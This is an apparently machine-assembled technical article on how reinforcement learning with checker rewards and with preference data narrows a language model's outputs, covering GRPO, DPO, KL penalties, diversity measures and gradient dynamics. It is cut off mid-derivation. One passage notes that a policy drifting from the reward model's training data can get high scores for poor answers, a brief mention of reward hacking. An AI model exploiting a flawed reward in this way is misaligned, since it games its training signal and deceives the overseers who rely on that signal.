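# How reinforcement learning with automatic rewards and with human preference data narrows a language model's outputs

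## What are the two kinds of training, and what counts as narrowing?

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. It answers a question by drawing one token, adding it to the text, and repeating until it draws an end marker. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt the model defines a distribution over all possible answers. Developers first fit this distribution to a huge body of text, which produces a base model. A base model given the same maths problem a hundred times will return many kinds of wrong answers, as well as right answers reached by more than one route.

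Developers then change the distribution by further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy in this role, produces answers, a reward source scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from people's judgements of which answer is better, or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that models often produce less varied outputs after further training than their base models do. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, one or a few kinds of answer take nearly all the probability, even though other answers are acceptable.

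Human raters are an obvious possible cause of narrowing. If people tend to prefer familiar text, a model that learns from their choices will drift towards familiar text too. If that were the only cause, a model that learned only from an automatic checker would keep its variety. Testing this takes care, because the two kinds of training can differ in several ways at once, and because "less varied" can mean several things, one of which is that the model is right more often.

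### One round of training with a checker

The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The method keeps the existing objective for learning from human preferences but replaces the learned scorer with a function that checks the answer and gives 10 points if it is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. Later work usually gives 1 and 0.

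The Chinese company DeepSeek used the approach on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model called R1-Zero straight from a base model, without first showing it worked solutions. One step went like this:

1. Take 32 questions and sample 16 answers to each from the current policy.
2. Check every answer. For maths, a rule compares the final result with the known one; for programming, a compiler runs the code against test cases. (A further reward, of equal weight, covered the layout of the response.)
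3. Convert the rewards within each group of 16 into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than its group.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage become more probable and those of an answer with a negative advantage less so. A limit on the change in probability ("clipping") keeps a single update from going too far.

Over 10,400 such steps, the model's output distribution changed enough to raise its single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

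The conversion into advantages follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the score an answer should get. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, at 1 point each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. All four correct answers get the same number, even if three repeat a textbook method and the fourth uses one the model has never produced before.

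Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how strongly a group moves the model when rewards are right-or-wrong. With k correct answers out of G, the update points from the average wrong answer towards the average correct one, scaled by √(k(G − k))/G. That factor peaks at an even split and is zero when the group is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. Of two popular variants, Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation and the method in *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups, but neither change separates one correct answer from another.

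### Training on comparisons

For a summary, a story or a piece of advice no program can check the answer, and developers turn to comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a base model on good example answers. The resulting model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and raters pick the better of each pair. A reward model, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that returns a single number, then learns scores that would account for those picks. The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to picks:

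P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

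Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the policy's parameters move so as to increase

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy produces, of log(policy's probability / reference model's probability). It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from, and β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for diverging from it.

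Developers have two reasons to apply the penalty. First, a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy that moves far from such text can get high scores for poor answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token for this reason. Second, Rafailov and colleagues credit the penalty with maintaining variety and "preventing mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". The exact optimum of the objective shows that how much variety the penalty can protect depends on β and on the gaps between rewards.

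Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. For any reward, the penalised objective has a known best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues ran that relation backwards: up to a constant for each prompt, the reward of an answer equals β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability). The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore fit the policy itself to the recorded picks, by minimising

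−log σ( β log[π(W)/π₀(W)] − β log[π(L)/π₀(L)] )

where W is the preferred answer, L the rejected one, π the policy, π₀ the reference model and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each update raises W relative to L, with most force on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. In its standard form DPO works through a fixed file of pairs, and the policy generates nothing along the way, whereas in RLVR and RLHF it learns from its own fresh samples.

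Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer in a comparison is only better than the other one, and that both may be correct or both wrong. Some rating scales have a midpoint for ties, but the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had none, so raters had to pick one answer even when they thought the two were equally good. Its developers then reduced the ratings to a win or loss before training the reward model.

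### Signal, ties and penalty

Actual training recipes freely mix the features associated with RLVR and RLHF. The label RLVR suggests an automatic checker, equal rewards for all correct answers and no penalty, while RLHF suggests human raters, a ranking of answers and a penalty. When two models differ in the variety of their outputs, any of these features could be the cause.

The training signal can come from checkers, human raters, AI judges or the model itself. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists self-consistency rewards, which score reasoning by how far the model's separate attempts agree. Much "preference" data now involves no people. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek used reward models that it describes as capturing human preferences, but the 66,000 pairs behind the helpfulness score came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each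 pair four times. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a later open family from the Allen Institute, describes training reasoning models on 200,000 preference pairs without using a judge. The preferred answer in each pair is whatever a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote, and the rejected answer is whatever a much weaker Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. So if an open model loses variety after "preference tuning", that alone is not evidence about human taste.

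The two kinds of reward also tend to differ in whether answers can tie. A right-or-wrong reward gives every correct answer the same score. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that the thousandth copy of a familiar solution therefore gets as much reward as a new one. A reward model returns a real number and almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, even where raters would split evenly. But a reward model doesn't have to learn from human preferences. The one in *DeepSeekMath* learned from a checker's verdicts, so correct answers could receive different scores although no person had expressed a preference between them. Conversely, *GLM-5* (2026), on a Chinese model of that name, describes judge models that give binary verdicts, which allow ties. Developers can also use a checker to build preference pairs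 that rank correct answers over incorrect ones but leave two correct answers unranked.

RLHF recipes normally include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but many recent RLVR recipes omit it. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. *GLM-5* removes the penalty to speed up learning, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, says the Kimi K2 and K3 models omit it too. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), however, keeps it because it made training steadier and slowed the loss of randomness in a model that could already reason at length. In RLHF, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and remarks that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

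Recipes that have a penalty also differ in how closely it holds the policy to the base model. The penalty's strength depends on β relative to the size of the rewards, so comparing β values from different papers is of little use. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift within each stretch of training but did not limit the total distance from the base model. Lambert explains that some newer recipes for tool-using agents limit a different kind of drift, the gap between the policy and the slightly different version that generated its samples. This steadies training but does not hold the policy near the base model.

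| Recipe | Source of the signal | Good answers | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Human raters, through a reward model | Ranked | Yes |
| *DeepSeekMath* | Reward model fitted to a checker's verdicts | Ranked | Yes (0.04) |
| *Tulu 3*, RLVR stage | Checker | Tied | Yes |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | Checker | Tied | Yes (0.001), moving reference |
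| *DAPO* | Checker | Tied | No |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | Judge models or evaluation systems | Tied | No |
| *Olmo 3*, DPO stage for reasoning | Stronger model's answer over weaker model's | Ranked | β inside the DPO loss |

### Fewer errors, fewer methods, plainer wording

Researchers use "sharpening" for almost any concentration of probability, including effects that are largely unrelated. When a model solves quadratic equations, for example, training may make wrong roots rarer, as intended. It may also make the model use the quadratic formula more often and factoring or completing the square less often, though all three methods work. Or it may make every solution open with the same sentence while the mathematics stays as varied as before.

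Karouzos and colleagues separate variety in methods from variety in errors by measuring the variety of all sampled answers and then of the correct ones alone. The difference between the two figures reflects the variety of the mistakes. Variety in wording needs its own measure, such as a count of distinct word sequences corrected for length, and it can change in the opposite direction from variety in content. On a story-writing task, they found that vocabulary became more varied after training while the stories became more similar in meaning.

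Counting different right answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. A mode is a group of outputs that count as the same. In ModeBench, a benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, the checker applies the rule by returning both whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents. For graph colouring, each valid colouring is a mode. For Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to hit a target, each way of computing the target is a mode. So on an ordinary maths problem with one right result, agreement on that result is success, and narrowing is a concern only if the model loses methods of reaching it.

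### How to measure variety

Entropy is the general-purpose measure of spread. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log p. This is zero if one outcome has all the probability and log m if m outcomes share it equally. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of outcomes. Researchers compute entropy over whole answers or, with less computation, over the next token. Entropy falls when errors disappear, when methods disappear and when wording becomes uniform, so researchers can't tell from a drop alone which of these happened.

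Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers have to estimate p, but plugging the observed success rate into this formula gives too low a result on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows. They can avoid this bias by drawing n samples (at least k), counting the c correct ones, and computing the probability that k samples picked at random from the n, without replacement, include at least one correct one.

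Over a set of problems, pass@k also measures coverage, meaning how many problems the model can still solve. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 5% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%. For a single problem, however, pass@k depends only on p, so it doesn't measure how p is divided among different correct answers.

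To measure that, d'Aliberti and colleagues define pairwise correct-mode diversity, the chance that two correct samples belong to different modes. If q is the share of correct answers in each mode, this equals 1 − Σ q². It is zero when all correct answers belong to one mode, 1 − 1/m when they are split equally among m modes, and undefined when the model is never right.

Their graph-colouring example has six valid colourings; the numbers that follow are invented. Before training, the model gives a valid colouring 10% of the time and one of a hundred wrong colourings the other 90%, with the valid ones equally likely and the wrong ones equally likely. Training could produce the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. It could also produce a policy that is right 90% of the time but gives the same colouring in 95% of those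 cases. The other five valid colourings share the remaining 5% of correct answers, and the wrong colourings are still equally likely.

| | Before training | Filtered model | Collapsed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected number of different correct colourings in 8 samples | 0.75 | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| Chance that two correct samples differ | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
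| Entropy over all answers | 4.65 | 1.79 | 1.04 |

Pass@8 rises and entropy falls in both cases, although the filtered model has lost no valid colouring. Even the collapsed policy produces more distinct correct colourings than before, because a second solution is more likely to appear when more of the answers are correct. Only the pairwise measure cleanly separates the two outcomes. The collapsed policy's loss is also absolute, since the probability of each of the five neglected colourings falls from 1.7% before training to 0.9% after it, while overall accuracy rises ninefold.

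Researchers measure the diversity of free text with an embedding, because no checker can identify the mode of an essay. An embedding is a network that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then take the average distance between pairs of samples. Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines a measure that is easier to interpret. It is computed from an n × n table of the similarities between n samples, where each sample has similarity 1 with itself. After the table is divided by n, its eigenvalues add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities, and the score is e raised to their entropy. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the score ranges from 1, when all samples are identical, to n, when they are all fully dissimilar. If four samples form two pairs of duplicates and the pairs are fully dissimilar from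 each other, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0 and the score is 2.

Such scores depend on the embedding network and on the text researchers give it. Karouzos and colleagues embed only a reasoning model's final response, without its chain of thought, so two outputs that reach the same short answer through quite different reasoning count as near duplicates.

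## Which output distribution does each reward ask for?

A training objective scores every possible distribution over answers, so for any reward we can work out which distribution would score highest if training were perfect. If that distribution is narrow, the developers asked for a narrow model. If it is broad, the narrowing must come from something other than the objective, such as the training procedure.

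### The best policy under a penalty

Take a single prompt, and write π, π₀ and r for the policy, the reference model and the reward, as before. Summed over the possible answers y, the penalised objective is

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds the maximum by rewriting this sum. Define a new distribution g by

g(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

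where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(g(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substitute that for r(y) in the objective, and the π₀ terms cancel, leaving

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ g)

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals g and the divergence is zero. The distribution g, known as a tilted or Gibbs distribution, is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

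For any two answers A and B, Z drops out of the ratio:

g(A)/g(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

So the ratio of A's probability to B's at the optimum depends on their initial ratio and on the gap between their rewards, measured in units of β. If A's reward is higher by β, the ratio is multiplied by about 2.7, and if it is higher by 10β, by about 22,000. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

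Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a rule for updating beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, when the reward doesn't separate two answers, as is usually the case in RLVR, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, two correct answers get the same reward, so the exponential factor is 1. The ratio of their probabilities under the optimum is then the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. The reward changes only the balance between correct and wrong answers, by multiplying the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β).

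In Dymetman's example, the base model gives five possible answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct, so the base model is right half the time. The filtered model drops the two wrong answers and doubles the probabilities of the other three, to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Of all the policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

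The optimum approaches the filtered model as β goes to 0. It puts 27% of its probability on wrong answers at β = 1, but only 0.005% at β = 0.1. The second answer is 2.2 times as likely as the first at every β.

The less often the base model is right, the smaller β must be for the optimum to reach a given accuracy. By Dymetman's formula, the optimum is right 90% of the time at β = 0.455 if the base model is right half the time, and at β = 0.228 if the base model is right a tenth of the time. On very hard problems, the optimum's accuracy is much more sensitive to β. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimum solves it about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

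Without a penalty, the optimum is no longer unique. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the RLVR objective is then the total probability of correct answers, regardless of how the policy divides it among them. In the five-answer example, the filtered model scores 1, as does any other policy that gives only correct answers, including one that always gives the first. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat across these policies. Recipes such as *DAPO* and *GLM-5* omit the penalty, so their objectives favor neither keeping nor losing variety among correct answers.

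When a single answer has the highest reward, maximising reward alone makes the policy collapse onto that answer, because putting any probability elsewhere lowers the average reward. When several answers tie for the top, a collapsed policy is only one of infinitely many that score equally well. Korbak and Perez's statement that this "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse" therefore holds only in the first case.

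Any penalty above zero breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model, but a small penalty gives it only a small advantage. Two policies that are always right differ in score by β times the difference in their KL divergences from the base model. That divergence is 0.69 for the filtered model and 2.30 for a policy that always gives the first answer, so the filtered model scores higher by 0.16 at β = 0.1 but by only 0.0016 at β = 0.001. At β = 0.001, a policy could raise its score by losing all its variety if doing so made it 0.2 percentage points more accurate.

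Dymetman similarly compares two imperfect policies. One is right 93% of the time and divides probability among the correct answers exactly as the filtered model does. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on the third answer. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the second policy a higher score when β is below about 0.064. Neither policy is optimal, so this ranking matters only if training stops short of the optimum or the network cannot represent it.

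### Graded scores

Suppose the same three correct answers get scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 instead of tying at 1, while the wrong ones still get 0. The table gives the optimum in each case as percentages, and the last column is the pairwise measure of diversity.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Wrong answers | Chance that two correct samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 22 | 18 | 50 | 0.64 |
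| Tied rewards, β = 1 | 14.6 | 32.2 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 0.64 |
| Tied rewards, β = 0.1 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 0.005 | 0.64 |
| Filtered model | 20 | 44 | 36 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Graded scores, β = 1 | 15.9 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 29.2 | 0.64 |
| Graded scores, β = 0.1 | 48.7 | 39.4 | 11.9 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Graded scores, β = 0.01 | 99.99 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.0002 |

At β = 1, the grading makes little difference. At β = 0.1, the first answer is more likely than the second, although the base model gave it less than half the second's probability. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 between grades is ten times β, and the model gives the first answer almost every time. The third answer, which a grader might call 80% as good as the best, appears about four times in a billion.

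GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress this exponential effect. They calculate that with β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the better of two equally familiar answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They also work out when two answers with different scores end up equally likely, which happens at

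β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log reference probability)

For the first two answers above, this value of β is 0.1/log(2.2), or about 0.127. With a larger β, the answer the base model makes more likely remains the more probable one, and with a smaller β, the higher-scoring answer becomes more probable. Balancing the two requires a β near this crossing point, which is different for every pair of answers.

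This calculation applies to scores from any source, including partial credit from a program, human ratings, and the checker-trained reward model in *DeepSeekMath*. It also applies when the gap between scores doesn't reflect a difference in quality. If a reward model scores one of two equally good proofs slightly higher because of its layout, a small enough β makes the model almost certain to produce that proof rather than the other.

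A mode, such as a method of solving a problem, can include many texts. The optimum's probability for a mode is proportional to the mode's probability under the reference model times the average of exp(r/β) over its texts. With right-or-wrong rewards, that average is the same for every mode made up of correct answers, so methods keep their relative shares just as single answers do. With graded scores and a small β, the highest-scoring texts dominate the average. One method can then lose probability to another because its best write-up scores slightly lower, and the wording within the favored method also narrows.

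Reversing the direction of the KL penalty does not remove the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues also analyse this reversed penalty, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's, and which some implementations of GRPO may have estimated by accident. Its optimum is proportional to π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratios. With the graded scores, the first answer gets about 68% of the probability at β = 0.1, more than under the usual penalty, and about 96% at β = 0.01, less than under the usual penalty. The alternatives therefore lose probability more slowly as β falls, but β still controls how much they lose.

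### When raters disagree

In RLHF the gaps between scores come from comparisons, which ties them to the share of raters who prefer each answer. If a share s of raters picks A over B, the Bradley–Terry formula reproduces that share exactly when r(A) − r(B) = log(s/(1 − s)). Putting this gap into the ratio for the optimum gives

g(A)/g(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives this result for two outcomes. The paper puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the optimum raises the odds among raters to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both outcomes equal probability, an 80/20 split of opinion becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001% at β = 0.1. A 60/40 split becomes 98/2, since 1.5 to the 10th power is about 58. The result also applies to DPO, which has the same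 optimum.

This happens even with a perfect reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula and represent the population exactly, the reward model's loss is lowest at the true scores. A reward model with those scores correctly predicts that 60% of raters will pick A.

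The distortion enters at the next step, when the policy is trained to maximise the scores. With a 60/40 split, A scores 0.405 higher than B, so the policy gets the most reward by always producing A. Xiao and colleagues note that without a penalty, even a 51/49 split would end with the majority's answer every time. If the reference model produces A and B equally often, the penalty makes the policy match the raters' split only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the penalty has a tenth of the strength needed to do this.

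Xiao and colleagues point out that real reward models often overfit their comparisons, in which case β partly corrects the scale of the scores. The exact powers therefore hold only for scores on the Bradley–Terry scale.

Whether a policy should copy the raters' split depends on why they disagree. Slocum and colleagues report a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the preference data they train on, and say much of it is probably random error. If 60% of raters pick the better answer and 40% pick the worse one by mistake, a policy that gives the better answer 98% of the time is better than one that copies the split, for the same reason that a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter.

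The case is different when both answers are worth having. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem on which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates will work. A policy that matched those shares would have a 98% chance of trying coordinates at least once in eight attempts. Once the split becomes 98/2, that chance falls to about 13%.

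They extend the argument to wording, claiming that when a person only weakly prefers one of two synonyms, the optimal policy would still use one of them nearly all the time. This is true only if β is very small. A 52/48 split becomes only 69/31 at β = 0.1 but reaches 99.97% at β = 0.01, and an exactly even split stays even.

A similar rule holds for more than two options, as long as a single set of scores can account for people's choices. Each option's probability is proportional to its reference probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of people who rank it first. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on reducing income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If the reference model gives all four equal probability and β = 0.1, the most popular policy gets a probability of 99.996%.

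These cases all assumed an even reference model. Xiao and colleagues focus mainly on uneven ones, which can distort the result even at β = 1. They use "preference collapse" to mean that a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the trained model. Suppose that the reference model gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, while raters favour B by 60 to 40. At β = 1 the optimum still gives A 98.5% of the time, so in this case the majority's preference has almost no effect. Lowering β gives the raters' preferences more weight. A's share falls to 63% at β = 0.1 and to 3% at β = 0.05, where the policy almost always gives the raters' favourite instead of the reference model's.

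Xiao and colleagues tested how uneven real reference models are by sampling two responses per prompt from each of two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing how the reference model and the reward model divided probability between the two responses. The reference model's share for one response was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's shares were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because a text's probability shrinks with every token.

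This is good evidence that the reference model can far outweigh the reward in a comparison between two particular texts. It is weaker evidence that whole opinions disappear, because thousands of different texts can express the same opinion, and their probabilities add up.

### Is an inherited imbalance a collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings, including equal rewards for all correct answers, the objective is "by construction, non-diverse". *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) seems to prove the opposite. It shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum of the ideal penalised objective never gives a correct mode a lower probability than it started with. The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct mode by the same factor and that of every wrong one by a smaller factor, then divides everything by Z. Z is an average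 of those factors, so it cannot exceed the larger one, and the probability of a correct mode cannot fall.

Both results follow from the same formula and imply that correct answers keep their relative probabilities, but the two groups apply different standards. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability, while Fan and colleagues call a change "over-sharpening" if the probability of any correct mode falls.

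Suppose an uneven base model gives three correct answers with probabilities 45%, 4% and 1%, and wrong answers the remaining 50% of the time. The filtered model gives the correct answers with probabilities 90%, 8% and 2%. There is no problem by Fan and colleagues' standard, since every correct answer is twice as likely as before, but the target is collapsed by GX-Chen and colleagues' standard, because one answer has 90% of the probability and two equally good ones are rare.

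Fan and colleagues' standard is better suited to judging whether training narrows the model. The chance that two correct samples differ is 0.18 both before and after training, so training has added no imbalance among the correct answers, and eight samples are now about twice as likely to include the rarest one. But GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the objective doesn't correct an existing imbalance and that lowering β doesn't help, which matters to anyone who wants varied answers.

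Fan and colleagues' standard also has limitations. In Dymetman's example, a policy that raised the first answer's probability from 10% to 60% and left the other two at 22% and 18% would meet it, although the chance that two correct samples differ would fall from 0.64 to 0.56. With the graded scores at β = 0.1, the third answer's probability drops from 18% to 12%, which counts as over-sharpening even though the answer is still easy to find.

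*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a much looser standard. It argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every answer some probability. The optimum does this for any β above zero, but an answer that appears four times in a billion would meet the standard.

With graded scores and a small β, GX-Chen and colleagues and Fan and colleagues would agree in their judgment. At β = 0.01, the second answer falls from 22% to 0.01%, which GX-Chen and colleagues would define as collapse and Fan and colleagues as over-sharpening. Fan and colleagues' guarantee applies to tied rewards and an ideal objective that takes every possible answer into account. They attribute the losses in actual RLVR runs partly to updates based on a small sample of answers.

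## Why does right-or-wrong training favour one correct answer when the reward does not?

When correct answers earn the same reward, shifting probability from one to another gains nothing, with or without a penalty. Yet models trained with a checker often end up favouring one correct answer, so the cause must lie in how probability shifts during training.

### One exact gradient step

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a logit z, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k). The average reward is J = Σ π_k r_k, and differentiating it gives

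∂J/∂z_i = π_i × (r_i − J)

With rewards of 1 and 0, J equals P, the total probability of a correct answer. A gradient step therefore raises the logit of a correct answer by an amount proportional to π_i(1 − P) and lowers that of a wrong one in proportion to π_i P. The log of the ratio between two answers is the difference between their logits, so for two correct answers

rate of change of log(π₁/π₂) = (1 − P)(π₁ − π₂)

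Two correct answers receive the same reward, but training reinforces the more probable one more strongly because it appears more often among the policy's samples and each appearance gets the same credit.

In Dymetman's five-answer example, P starts at 0.5 and two of the correct answers have probabilities of 0.22 and 0.10. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises their logits by 0.11 and 0.05. Both answers become more likely, at 0.248 and 0.106, but the gap between their logits grows by 0.06, which raises the ratio of their probabilities from 2.20 to 2.34.

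Following the same rule in very small steps gives the path below. The middle columns show how the policy divides its correct answers.

| Chance of a correct answer | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Chance that two correct samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 11% | 57% | 32% | 0.56 |
| 99% | 4% | 79% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 94% | 5% | 0.12 |

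As training continues along this path, the policy approaches always giving the second answer. Most of the variety disappears late, when there is little accuracy left to gain. The first answer's probability rises from 10% to about 12%, then falls to under 4% by the time the policy is 99% accurate. At the ideal optimum, it would have doubled to 20%.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* derives the same drift for GRPO, with the advantage of a correct answer in place of 1 − P. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves along the path but, in this exact version, not the path itself.

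### When ties would survive

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove the general result in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The log-ratio of the probabilities of answers i and j changes at the rate π_i a_i − π_j a_j, where a_i is answer i's reward minus the average reward. When the two answers have equal rewards, this reduces to the expression above.

The paper's abstract describes a different rule, in which the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward. Under that rule, answers with equal rewards would keep their ratio, and training would move toward the filtered model. The rule does hold for the natural policy gradient, an update that adds each answer's advantage to its logit without multiplying by the answer's probability. In the five-answer example, it would add 0.5 to the logit of every correct answer and subtract 0.5 from every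 wrong one, leaving the ratio at 2.20. PPO and GRPO follow the ordinary gradient, so the theorem describes them better.

Both rules assume exact averages over all possible answers, very small steps, a separate logit for every answer and no KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable even with a KL penalty, but their proof doesn't include one, and adding it changes the result. The penalty has no effect at the first step, because the policy still equals the reference model and the gradient of the divergence is zero. As the ratio between tied answers drifts, the penalty pushes it back. The only resting point at which every answer keeps some probability is the tilted distribution, where tied answers have their original ratio. In this idealised setting, a penalty can therefore undo the drift, though perhaps only after very long training.

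The assumption of separate logits is more troubling. A thousand-token solution has a tiny probability, so if every text had its own logit, π₁ − π₂ would be almost zero and there would be practically no drift. The argument applies to real models only if texts that use the same method become more or less likely together, as though each method had a single logit.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, offer some evidence that reinforcing one correct solution mainly helps others that use the same method. Training on one text changes the log-probability of another by approximately the learning rate, times the first text's advantage, times the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. They computed these dot products for correct solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, wrote to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, and had another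 language model sort the solutions by method. The products were positive and much larger for pairs with the same method than for pairs with different methods, where they were close to zero or negative. Reinforcing an algebraic solution, for example, thus tends to make other algebraic solutions more likely but does little to raise the probability of geometric ones.

Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to move through a grid with two end points that earned equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy reached both early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples went to the one with 35 paths, despite a bonus for randomness.

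### What a small group of samples changes

Updates that follow the exact gradient keep two equally likely correct answers equally likely. But real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, so chance alone can make one answer more likely than the other.

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the update from one sampled answer with advantage A. Its own logit changes by η(1 − π)A, where η is the learning rate, and the logit of every other answer o changes by −ηπ_o A. In GRPO the advantages in a group add up to zero, so when we average over the group the terms containing π cancel. What remains is simple:

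change in z_i = η × (times answer i appeared) × (its advantage) / (group size)

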